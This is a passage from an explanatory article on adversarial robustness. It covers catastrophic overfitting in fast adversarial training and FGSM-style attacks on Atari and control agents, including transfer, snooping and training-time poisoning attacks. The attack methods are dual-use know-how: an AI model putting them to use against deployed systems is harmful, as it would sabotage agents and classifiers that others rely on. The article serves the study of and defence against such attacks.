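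Examples computed on a different network also help check for masking, since they don't depend on the target's gradient. The 2014 MNIST network misclassified 19.6% of examples computed on an ordinary network, only slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when they were computed from its own gradient. Masking therefore can't explain much of its resistance to single-step attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

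One-step training often works for a while and then fails abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. To measure how linear the loss is inside the box, they used gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and at a random point nearby:

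$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos\!\big(\nabla_x J(x),\ \nabla_x J(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n$$

It equals 1 if the loss is linear in the box and is near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated.

For the first twenty or so epochs (passes through the training images), alignment was high. One FGSM step found nearly the worst perturbation, and the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. The network was becoming robust to both attacks.

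Around epoch 23, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch, and the FGSM step no longer pointed towards the harmful images. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. From then on, the perturbed training images were easy for the network to classify, so training on them did little to make it robust again.

In a much smaller network, with one convolutional layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the cause to one filter, which had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On a clean image most of its ReLUs were off, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient's direction. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't identify a filter like this in deep networks.

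In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255, close to the 8/255 used in training, but dropped sharply at 2/255. The smaller perturbation did more damage because the network had learned the right answer only for perturbations of about the size used in training. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting.

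### The random start

Wong and colleagues found that a small change to the attack could prevent the collapse. They start from a random point in the box, take one sign step of size 1.25ε and clip the result back into the box. Their CIFAR-10 networks, trained and tested at ε = 8/255, scored as follows:

| Training examples | Clean | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
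| Random start, step ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| Random start, step 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| Random start, step 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, one-step training with a random start gave 88.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.9% for PGD training. At ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues also used an exact solver to search the whole box around each digit. It certified 96.8% accuracy for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one, so gradient masking can't account for the result.

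Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that plain FGSM fails because its examples always lie at corners of the box, whereas a random start also covers the interior. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner. The resulting network was as robust as one trained on ordinary PGD examples (50.6% against 50.5%), so the use of corners does not explain why plain FGSM fails.

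They attribute the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations. After clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance. When they stopped both runs early, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well, with 45.4% accuracy under PGD against 45.6% for the random-start method.

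*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that random starts help a network recover after a collapse has begun. In its test, plain FGSM training also produced a robust network if a few batches (small groups of images, each used for one update of the weights) of PGD training followed each collapse. This is compatible with the shorter-step explanation, since random starts could both make collapses rarer and help reverse them.

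Random-start training is only a partial remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it still collapsed at ε = 10/255. In the longer runs reported in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse in their experiments even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. But when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*) ran GradAlign three times at ε = 16/255 with a different training set-up, training collapsed every time.

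### Second-order corrections

If curvature makes a single step miss, an estimate of the curvature should give a better step. The SORA method of Teymourian and colleagues gets this estimate from two gradients: g at the starting point, and g′ after a step of size α in the direction p = sign(g). Along that direction, the slope of the loss is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

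$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

In an earlier toy case, changing a pixel by η changed the loss by η − 6η², and FGSM with ε = 0.25 overshot the peak. A trial step of 0.05 lowers the slope in that case from 1 to 0.4, so the formula gives a step of 0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.083, which lands on the peak. If r is 1 or more, the loss isn't levelling off and the attack takes the largest step allowed.

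One-step training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. SORA averages r over earlier batches and uses a fixed numerator of 0.02 in place of α. It draws a separate step size for each pixel between zero and α*, which stops the network from adapting to one distance. The cosine between g and g′ also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

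On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout, so the correction has little effect there. It matters much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. At ε = 8/255, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two other one-step methods designed to avoid collapse scored below 2%. Removing the step-size estimate lowered SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a one-step method will be stable on other images.

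You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, correct the training loss instead of the attack. Let f(x) be the network's raw class scores and Δ = f(x+η) − f(x) the change that the perturbation causes. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores and its curvature is at most ½, which gives

$$J(x+\eta) \;\le\; J(x) + \Delta\cdot\nabla_f J(x) + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

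Minimising the right-hand side discourages any large change in the scores, even one that leaves the loss low. You and Lee report that this makes existing one-step methods more robust. However, the bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found, so a more harmful perturbation may exist elsewhere in the box.

### Triggers or drifting weights?

Two papers from 2026 explain the collapse differently. In April, Zhao and colleagues compared it to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training images so that the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the picture. They propose that FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network learns to classify images by that pattern. This explanation resembles label leaking, but it also explains why the network loses its resistance to other attacks.

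To test the idea, they averaged the perturbation directions for each class and penalised the network when individual perturbations resembled their class average. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, random-start training without the penalty ended at 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. With the penalty, accuracy was 44.2% under FGSM and 34.0% under PGD. They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks. When they penalised those weights, training stayed stable in all three runs.

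The penalties worked in these experiments, but a penalty can stabilise training for reasons other than the one Zhao and colleagues propose. Their own measurements also complicate their explanation. In collapsed networks, the perturbations for different classes largely overlapped, and for one of their two training methods, they say the class patterns made up only a marginal part of the perturbation.

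Pan (November 2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause of catastrophic overfitting in the path the weights take during training. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of past weights. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

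Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged ones to the collapsed ones. Robustness fell by between 69% and 77% of its value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On this account, the weights drift into the collapse without training pushing them there, and training does not push them back because the loss hardly changes.

The 7.5% figure may understate how much the loss changed. Pan's training procedure uses label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence in the correct class. At Pan's setting, with ten classes, the loss can't fall below about 1.4, while a network that guesses evenly has a loss of 2.3. A 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of the gap between those values, so training could favour the collapsed weights to some extent, as the trigger account suggests. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, since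 a network could drift towards weights that respond to a trigger.

Pan's experiments also show that a PGD test with few steps can miss the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, but ten-step PGD defeated the network.

The remedy based on the drift account is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points. The result is sensitive to timing. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.9%. Resetting doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. It needs a training method whose average stays robust, and Pan built one by adding penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images.

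### One-step and multi-step training in 2026

Published methods are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, schedules and data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) therefore retrained 21 methods under common settings, with three runs each. The table shows a selection. "AA" is accuracy under AutoAttack, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 AA | Tiny-ImageNet AA |
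|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min | 26.9% | 19.8% |

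NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training. Plain FGSM scores above zero because Pan and Yao kept whichever checkpoint from each run did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods beat PGD without weight averaging by a large margin. But Pan and Yao describe averaging as part of the common set-up for all methods, so PGD with averaged weights is the fairer comparison, and the best one-step methods roughly tie with it. LIET comes within half a point of it on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the training time, but its clean accuracy is lower. The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, where LIET scores 50.5% on clean images and PGD with averaged weights scores 57.6%.

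Which method scores higher can also depend on the attack used for testing. Under fifty-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET scores 56.0% and PGD training with averaged weights scores 54.2%, but LIET is slightly behind under AutoAttack. Some methods also give inconsistent results across datasets or runs. NuAT does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the two harder datasets, and the ELLE method averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs.

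Pan's method with resets has since reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. It equals PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on the other two datasets. A CIFAR-10 run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest earlier one-step methods. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged only 29.1%. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, although a reset occurred in only one of them. Pan calculates that no collapses in four runs is still consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. No resets occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so those scores come from the underlying training method alone.

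Even where one-step training now matches PGD training, the resulting networks are only modestly robust. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the best networks in these comparisons misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images and nearly four fifths of the Tiny-ImageNet test images.

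## How was the method applied to Atari agents, and how far did their scores fall?

Frames of Pong aren't labeled with the correct move, so Huang and colleagues needed a substitute for that label. For DQN agents, they also needed a way to get a usable gradient.

### The agent's own choice as the label

They take the agent's preferred action as correct. If the policy gives action a the probability π(a|x), the loss is the cross-entropy against that action:

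$$J(\theta, x) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

An FGSM step on this loss lowers the probability of the move the agent was most likely to make. The method relies on the agent playing well, because making a bad move less likely may improve its play.

The loss also doesn't reflect what the other moves would do. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the same loss at about the same time. Their Pong agent had six actions with only three different effects: up, down and no movement. If such an agent divides its probability almost evenly between two actions that both move the paddle up, the attack can raise the loss a lot by shifting probability from one to the other, but the paddle still goes up. A higher loss therefore doesn't always mean a worse move or a lost point.

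FGSM does not work directly on a DQN agent's policy, which gives the action with the highest Q-value a probability of 1 and every other action 0. For almost every input, a very slight change to a pixel doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value, so the loss stays at −log 1 = 0. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM produces no perturbation. Huang and colleagues solve this by applying the softmax function to the Q-values, as if they were class scores. The attacker uses the resulting probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still plays the action with the highest Q-value.

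### An example with three Q-values

Suppose a DQN agent in Pong rates its three moves as follows:

| Move | Q-value | $e^Q$ | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.49 |
| Stay | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.40 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.11 |

The agent plays Up, so the loss is −log 0.49 = 0.71. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_x J = 0.40\,\nabla_x (Q_{\text{stay}} - Q_{\text{up}}) + 0.11\,\nabla_x (Q_{\text{down}} - Q_{\text{up}}).$$

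A step along this gradient helps close the gaps between Up's Q-value and those of Stay and Down. Stay gets almost four times the weight because its Q-value is closer to Up's.

The agent changes its move once the gap between Up and Stay, G = 0.2, has closed. To first order, a perturbation within the L-infinity bound can lower G by at most ε times the L1 norm of G's gradient. The condition for closing the gap is therefore

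$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{28{,}224} \left|\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}\right| \;\ge\; 0.2.$$

With ε = 0.001, the sum must be at least 200, an average of about 0.007 per input value. At that rate, turning one pixel from black to white would change the gap by only 3.5%. A network can therefore change its move when every pixel shifts by a thousandth, even if no single pixel has much effect. Down trails Up by 1.5, so overtaking it would require an average rate of about 0.053.

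FGSM may need slightly more than this, because it follows the signs of the whole loss gradient, and on some pixels the term for Down outweighs the term for Stay. The balance depends on the softmax temperature, a number that the attacker divides the Q-values by before applying the softmax. Huang and colleagues set it to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, Stay would have more than 400,000 times the weight of Down, and FGSM would in effect target only the gap between the two best moves.

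### Four games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues used DQN, A3C and TRPO to train agents for each of four Atari games: Pong and the shooting games Chopper Command, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All the agents used the small convolutional network of Mnih and colleagues, which has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 32 filters of 4 by 4, then a layer of 256 units. Because the architecture is the same throughout, the comparison is between training methods.

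For each combination of game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three policies that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one policy that met this threshold. The study therefore covers at most 36 policies. Each result is the average return over ten complete runs of the game, with the attacker perturbing the agent's input at every step.

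They tried several values of ε under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits, scaling the L2 and L1 budgets to match the L-infinity budget as described earlier.

### How far the scores fell

Every combination of game and training algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases, an L-infinity perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. Saving the frame to an 8-bit file would erase a change this small, which matters if the attacker can't alter the network's input directly. DQN agents were more vulnerable than those trained with the other algorithms, most clearly to L-infinity perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

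Part of that difference could come from the way the agents choose their moves. Suppose a perturbation changes the scores for Up and Stay in the example above to 1.89 and 1.91. The DQN agent always plays the move with the highest score, so it would never play Up in this position. An agent that sampled its move from the softmax probabilities would still play Up 44% of the time, compared with 49% before. The DQN agent therefore errs every time a perturbation pushes the wrong move's score even slightly above the right one's, but smaller perturbations don't change its move at all. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

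For the same ε, L1 perturbations did the most damage, as expected from the geometry of the matched budgets. At ε = 0.001, an L1 attacker can turn about seven pixels in each of the four frames from black to white. Against one Pong agent, the L1 attack added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

Unlike the perturbation that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, a false ball is visible. It also resembles something that matters in the game, so a person might hesitate too. The L-infinity results are therefore better evidence that agents react to patterns people can't see.

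*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Tekgul and Marchal (2021) with two colleagues, gives exact scores for a similar attack. They trained agents for Pong, Breakout and Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Besides DQN, they used A2C, a variant of A3C in which the copies of the agent update the network together, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO. Their DQN agents had these average returns over ten games:

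| Game | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −19.9 | −20.5 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, the Pong agent went from winning every point to losing every point, slightly worse than the −20.4 that Mnih and colleagues report for random play. The A2C and PPO agents also lost all their performance at this ε, except the PPO agent in Freeway. Scores in these two games were already at or near the minimum, so larger perturbations could lower them little, if at all.

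In these experiments, the agent's input at each step holds four frames, three of which it has already stored. FGSM computes a new perturbation for all four, so the same frame needs a different perturbation each time the agent uses it. Tekgul and Marchal point out that the attacker must therefore overwrite the agent's memory, and that anyone who can do that could ruin the agent's play without computing adversarial examples. FGSM was fast enough to run during play against their DQN agent in Pong, taking 1.3 milliseconds per perturbation with about 16 milliseconds available before the next frame.

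### Perturbations computed on another agent

There was reason to doubt that such perturbations would transfer from one agent to another. Image classifiers for the same task usually learn from similar fixed sets of images, but an agent's training data depends on its own moves. Two agents that start from different random weights therefore see different situations and might learn to respond to different features of the image.

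Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of black-box attacker, both with access to the game. The first knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, but not the random starting weights, and computes perturbations on another policy trained the same way. The second doesn't know the algorithm either and uses a policy trained with a different one. The researchers tried every available pairing of attacking and target policies among the top performers.

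The less the attacker knew, the weaker the attack:

1. Perturbations computed on the target itself lowered the return most.
2. Perturbations from another policy trained with the same algorithm came next.
3. Perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm did the least damage, though in most games they still lowered the return significantly, especially at larger ε.

L1 perturbations were an exception, since for most games and algorithms they did nearly as much harm when they came from a policy trained with another algorithm as when they came from the target policy. This may be because they can add something like the false ball in Pong. Any agent that has learned Pong has to react to a small bright object in the ball's path, whatever algorithm trained it. The effect of a faint pattern over the whole frame probably depends more on the details of one network's weights.

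A few weeks earlier, in January 2017, Behzadan and Munir had reported in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that perturbations transferred between two DQN networks. They used a version of Pong written in Python, with inputs of four 80-by-80 frames. At intervals during training, they took 100 random observations from the agent's memory and computed perturbations meant to make the agent choose a randomly selected wrong action. They computed these with FGSM and with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a small number of influential pixels. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected a second network.

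That figure is hard to compare with the results of Huang and colleagues. The second network had a similar architecture and had trained on the same stored experience as the first, which should make transfer easier. Behzadan and Munir also counted changed decisions on single observations rather than points lost in a game.

In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) removed the attacker's access to the game. Their attacker can alter the frames that reach the agent but can otherwise only watch it play, and trains a substitute network on whatever signals are visible:

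- If the attacker sees the agent's actions, an "imitator" learns to predict the next action.
- If the attacker sees the rewards, an "assessor" learns to predict the future reward from the current frames.
- If the attacker sees only the frames, a "psychic" learns to predict the next frame.

The assessor and the psychic output numbers instead of choices, so there is no preferred action to use as a label. Using the network's own prediction as the label would give a loss of zero, so Inkawhich and colleagues add a small constant to the prediction and use the sum instead.

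They attacked DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, with five values of ε and ten games for each. For comparison, they also used a surrogate agent trained in the game itself. In all four games, the imitator lowered scores about as much as the surrogate did. The assessor usually needed a larger ε for the same effect. The psychic was generally weaker, but it roughly matched the others in Breakout, where the next frame is predictable because everything moves either in response to the player or by fixed rules.

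These results are stronger evidence of transfer than the 2017 results, because a network that predicts pictures has a different output and loss from one that chooses moves. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a substitute only has to learn a related task, since it then picks out similar features of the image. The imitator trained for 2.5 million iterations on batches of 64 observations, with 30 passes over each set of 100,000 observations. It therefore needed more than five million observations, or about four days of watching the agent play at fifteen decisions a second.

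Inkawhich and colleagues also tried an iterative attack with momentum, which averages gradients over several steps, and found that it transferred no better than a single-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute network.

### Perturbed frames during learning

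The main purpose of Behzadan and Munir's work was to corrupt an agent while it was still learning. DQN computes its training target from the next observation. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ to that observation, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s' + \delta,\, a'),$$

where s′ is the next observation and $\hat Q$ is an older copy of the network that training updates only at intervals. The attacker never touches the score or the weights. The agent corrupts its own weights by learning from the altered pictures.

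The attacker first trains a separate agent on the reverse of the game's reward, so that it learns to lose. During the attack, the attacker trains a replica of the target on the observations the target receives. For each new observation, the attacker finds the action the losing agent would take, computes a perturbation that makes the replica choose that action, and adds it to the frames before the target receives them. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also makes the target choose that action. Behzadan and Munir used JSMA, not FGSM, for this final experiment.

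The target soon earned lower rewards than an agent learning without interference, and kept losing for the rest of the experiment. In their later survey, *The Faults in Our π\*s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) add that the target learned a policy that always loses in almost as many training steps as an undisturbed agent needs to learn to play well.

The demonstration used only one game, against a simple scripted opponent. The ordinary agent was not very strong, winning 51% on average after sixteen hours of training and over 80% after two weeks. The attacker must also be present throughout training and know the reward, the input format and roughly how often the older copy is updated. Huang and colleagues instead attack agents that have finished learning, as does most later work on FGSM.

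### Is random noise just as harmful?

An agent's score might collapse under any change to its input, even random noise that no attacker chose. Atari frames contain no natural noise, so training only on clean frames does not teach an agent to ignore it.

Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent that had learned Pong from 42-by-42-pixel frames. FGSM attacks succeeded with an ε of 0.001 or 0.005. Random noise had little effect when its maximum, β, was 0.02 or less, but severely reduced the agent's score when β was 0.05 or more. The noise therefore had to be tens of times larger than the smaller FGSM perturbation to do serious harm.

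The linear argument predicts a ratio of this order. For n weights of equal size, the predicted ratio is √n, which is 42 for the 1,764 values in a 42-by-42 frame.

But the noise in this experiment could only brighten pixels, because Kos and Song drew each value uniformly from the range between 0 and β. At β = 0.05, it brightened the whole frame by 0.025 on average, 25 times the size of the smaller FGSM perturbation. Random changes centered on zero tend to cancel out, but this brightening shifts the output of a linear unit by 0.025 times the sum of its weights, which is zero only if the positive and negative weights balance. Some of the damage at β = 0.05 may therefore come from the brightening. This doesn't weaken the case for FGSM, since noise centered on zero would probably have done less harm, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that noise the agent could tolerate.

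Other experiments disagree on whether random noise alone lowers scores. Tekgul and Marchal found that it caused no significant drop at any ε up to 0.01. FGSM at ε = 0.01 reduced their DQN agent's score in Pong to −21. Inkawhich and colleagues found that even small uniform noise significantly lowered the scores of agents trained on clean frames. They therefore added noise during training and used only agents trained this way in their transfer experiments. Their perturbations still worked on these agents, so general sensitivity to noise can't fully explain the perturbations' effect.

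Kos and Song also mapped the actions their agent chose as they shifted a single frame along the FGSM direction and a random direction at right angles to it. The map was a patchwork, even after they merged actions that have the same effect. This seems to conflict with the broad regions of wrong answers in image classifiers, but chance alone would produce a patchwork if the agent gave several moves nearly equal probabilities in that frame. The agent picks its moves at random from a distribution, and each point on the map shows the most common of only seven picks.

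### Are DQN agents really the easiest to fool?

Later work confirms that agents trained with many algorithms are vulnerable, but it doesn't establish that DQN is reliably the worst.

Huang and colleagues compared at most three policies for each game and algorithm, all selected for high scores, but two runs of the same algorithm can turn out very differently. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, cite earlier findings that the random seed and small differences in code affect how well an agent learns, and that PPO's usual advantage over TRPO may come mainly from such code details. The amount of training in the original comparison also differed by algorithm. A3C and TRPO agents each trained for 200 million steps, while DQN agents trained for two days on different hardware.

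Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared DQN with A3C in five games. The DQN agents were more vulnerable in most of them, but not in Pong, one of the three games where Huang and colleagues had seen the clearest difference. In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir count this result as agreeing with Huang and colleagues and don't mention the exception. Lin, Hong and colleagues also used a different attack, which replaced FGSM with a slower optimiser and pushed the agent towards the action it ranked lowest.

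Lin and colleagues suggest that skill may matter more than the algorithm, because A3C usually plays Atari games better than DQN and a stronger agent may be harder to fool. This fits a finding by Behzadan and Munir from January 2017. As their DQN agent trained, the success rate of FGSM at a fixed perturbation size fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations. If skill is the cause, comparing a strong A3C agent with a weaker DQN agent is a poor test of the algorithms. Matching agents by their scores on clean frames would be fairer.

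An agent can also lose much of its return because it recovers poorly from wrong moves, even if its network is hard to fool. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, isolated this effect by assuming that every attack succeeds. Their agents balanced a pole on a cart, with a maximum return of 500, and the attacker could force them to take the worst action at a few chosen moments. With five forced actions, the DQN agent lost about 462 points, the PPO agent 268 and the A2C agent 224.

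This matches the 2017 ranking and suggests that DQN's weakness may lie partly in how it behaves after a mistake. But these agents received four numbers instead of images, and their training differed greatly in length. DQN trained for 100,000 steps, A2C for 500,000 and PPO for a million. The ranking only partly follows training time, since A2C did best with half as many steps as PPO, but DQN trained far less than either.

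In Tekgul and Marchal's tests on images at ε = 0.01, nearly every agent lost its entire score, so the results barely rank the agents. The ranking of even two fixed agents can depend on how often the attacker perturbs frames. Fujimoto and colleagues applied FGSM to trained A2C and PPO agents in a range of Atari games. Under continuous attack, PPO agents generally did as badly as A2C agents or worse, and much worse in Qbert and Space Invaders at the largest perturbations. When the attack hit random frames, PPO agents tended to do better than A2C agents, though the difference was significant only in Pong. Fujimoto and colleagues think this is because PPO agents recover better on the clean frames.

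How agents rank under attack can also depend on the attack method. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found this in *RoAd-RL*, using two simulations with small numerical inputs, a lunar lander and a motorway. They averaged each agent's return over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the return without attack. On the lunar lander, the DQN agent kept 79% of its return under FGSM and 85% under PGD. An agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous controls such as engine thrust, kept 97% under FGSM but only 59% under PGD.

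So neither agent is more robust than the other under both attacks. The two also faced different perturbation limits, because Mohan and colleagues used the L-infinity norm for agents with discrete actions and the L2 norm for those with continuous ones. In the motorway task, all three undefended agents kept at least 96% of their return under either attack. The PPO agent for the lunar lander had learned so little that small perturbations often raised its score.

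## Which perturbations cost an agent the most over a whole episode?

Huang and colleagues perturb every frame so that the agent's preferred action becomes less likely. Their loss doesn't account for how harmful the replacement action is or whether the choice of action matters at that moment, though both affect the score. Later researchers targeted particular actions and moments, and then trained a second agent to carry out the attack.

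### Aiming at the worst action

The Pong agent in the earlier example gave Up a Q-value of 2.0, Stay 1.8 and Down 0.5, so an FGSM step on the original loss mainly narrows the gap between Up and Stay. If the attack works, the agent will probably choose Stay, which by its own estimate reduces future reward by 0.2, whereas choosing Down would reduce it by 1.5.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, aim at the action with the lowest Q-value instead. They keep the softmax step of Huang and colleagues but minimise the cross-entropy towards that worst action:

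$$J(s) = -\log \pi(a_w\mid s), \qquad a_w = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$$

For the Pong agent the worst action is Down, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_s J = 0.49\,\nabla_s (Q_{\text{up}} - Q_{\text{down}}) + 0.40\,\nabla_s (Q_{\text{stay}} - Q_{\text{down}}).$$

A step against this gradient raises Down's Q-value relative to both of the others. Pattanaik and colleagues prove that the objective is optimal only in the sense that minimising it maximises the probability of the worst action. With a small ε, Down may not make up its gap of 1.5, and the agent may still play Up when the original loss would at least have made it stay still.

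Their full attack tries several random step lengths along the gradient direction, finds which action the agent would take at each point, and keeps the point whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. A simpler version tests random perturbations in the same way, without using a gradient.

Pattanaik and colleagues tested these attacks on agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. One agent balanced a pole on a cart. The other drove an underpowered car up a hill and lost a point for every step. In both tasks, the gradient attack with checking lowered the return most and the random search came second, ahead of the attack of Huang and colleagues.

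This is weak evidence about agents that act on images, because the cart-pole agent receives only four numbers and the car's agent two, so a random search can cover the possibilities well. In an Atari input with 28,224 values, random changes mostly cancel out. The checking may also matter more than the new objective, because a version that followed the gradient for several steps and kept the end point without checking it did worse than random search.

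### Continuous actions

Robots usually choose quantities, such as the torque at each joint, instead of picking actions from a list. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains two networks for such tasks. The actor π(s) outputs an action, and the critic Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from that action. To attack a DDPG agent, Pattanaik and colleagues changed the observation s to lower Q(s, π(s)).

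Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found a mistake in this formula. The perturbed observation should affect only what the actor sees, because the robot's real situation stays the same. The attacker should therefore hold the critic's first input at the true state $s_0$ and search for the observation ŝ that minimises

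$$Q(s_0,\ \pi(\hat s)).$$

The uncorrected version partly searches for observations that seem to show a bad situation, such as a robot about to fall over, whether or not they make the agent choose a bad action. Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected version succeeded more often.

A single gradient step can still fail here. If the actor has learned the action that the critic rates highest, a slight change to that action hardly changes the critic's estimate, so the gradient at the clean observation is close to zero. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still tests its agents with a one-step attack of this type, a variant of FGSM that passes the critic's gradient back through the actor to the observation.

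The attack also depends on a good critic, but PPO and TRPO learn only the value V(s) of a state, not of each action. An attacker who minimises V(ŝ) is again searching for observations that the critic rates as bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed two attacks that don't need the agent's own critic. The first, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic on the trained agent's behaviour and penalises the critic if its value estimates change sharply when the action changes slightly. The second, maximal action difference, searches for the observation that most changes the agent's distribution over actions.

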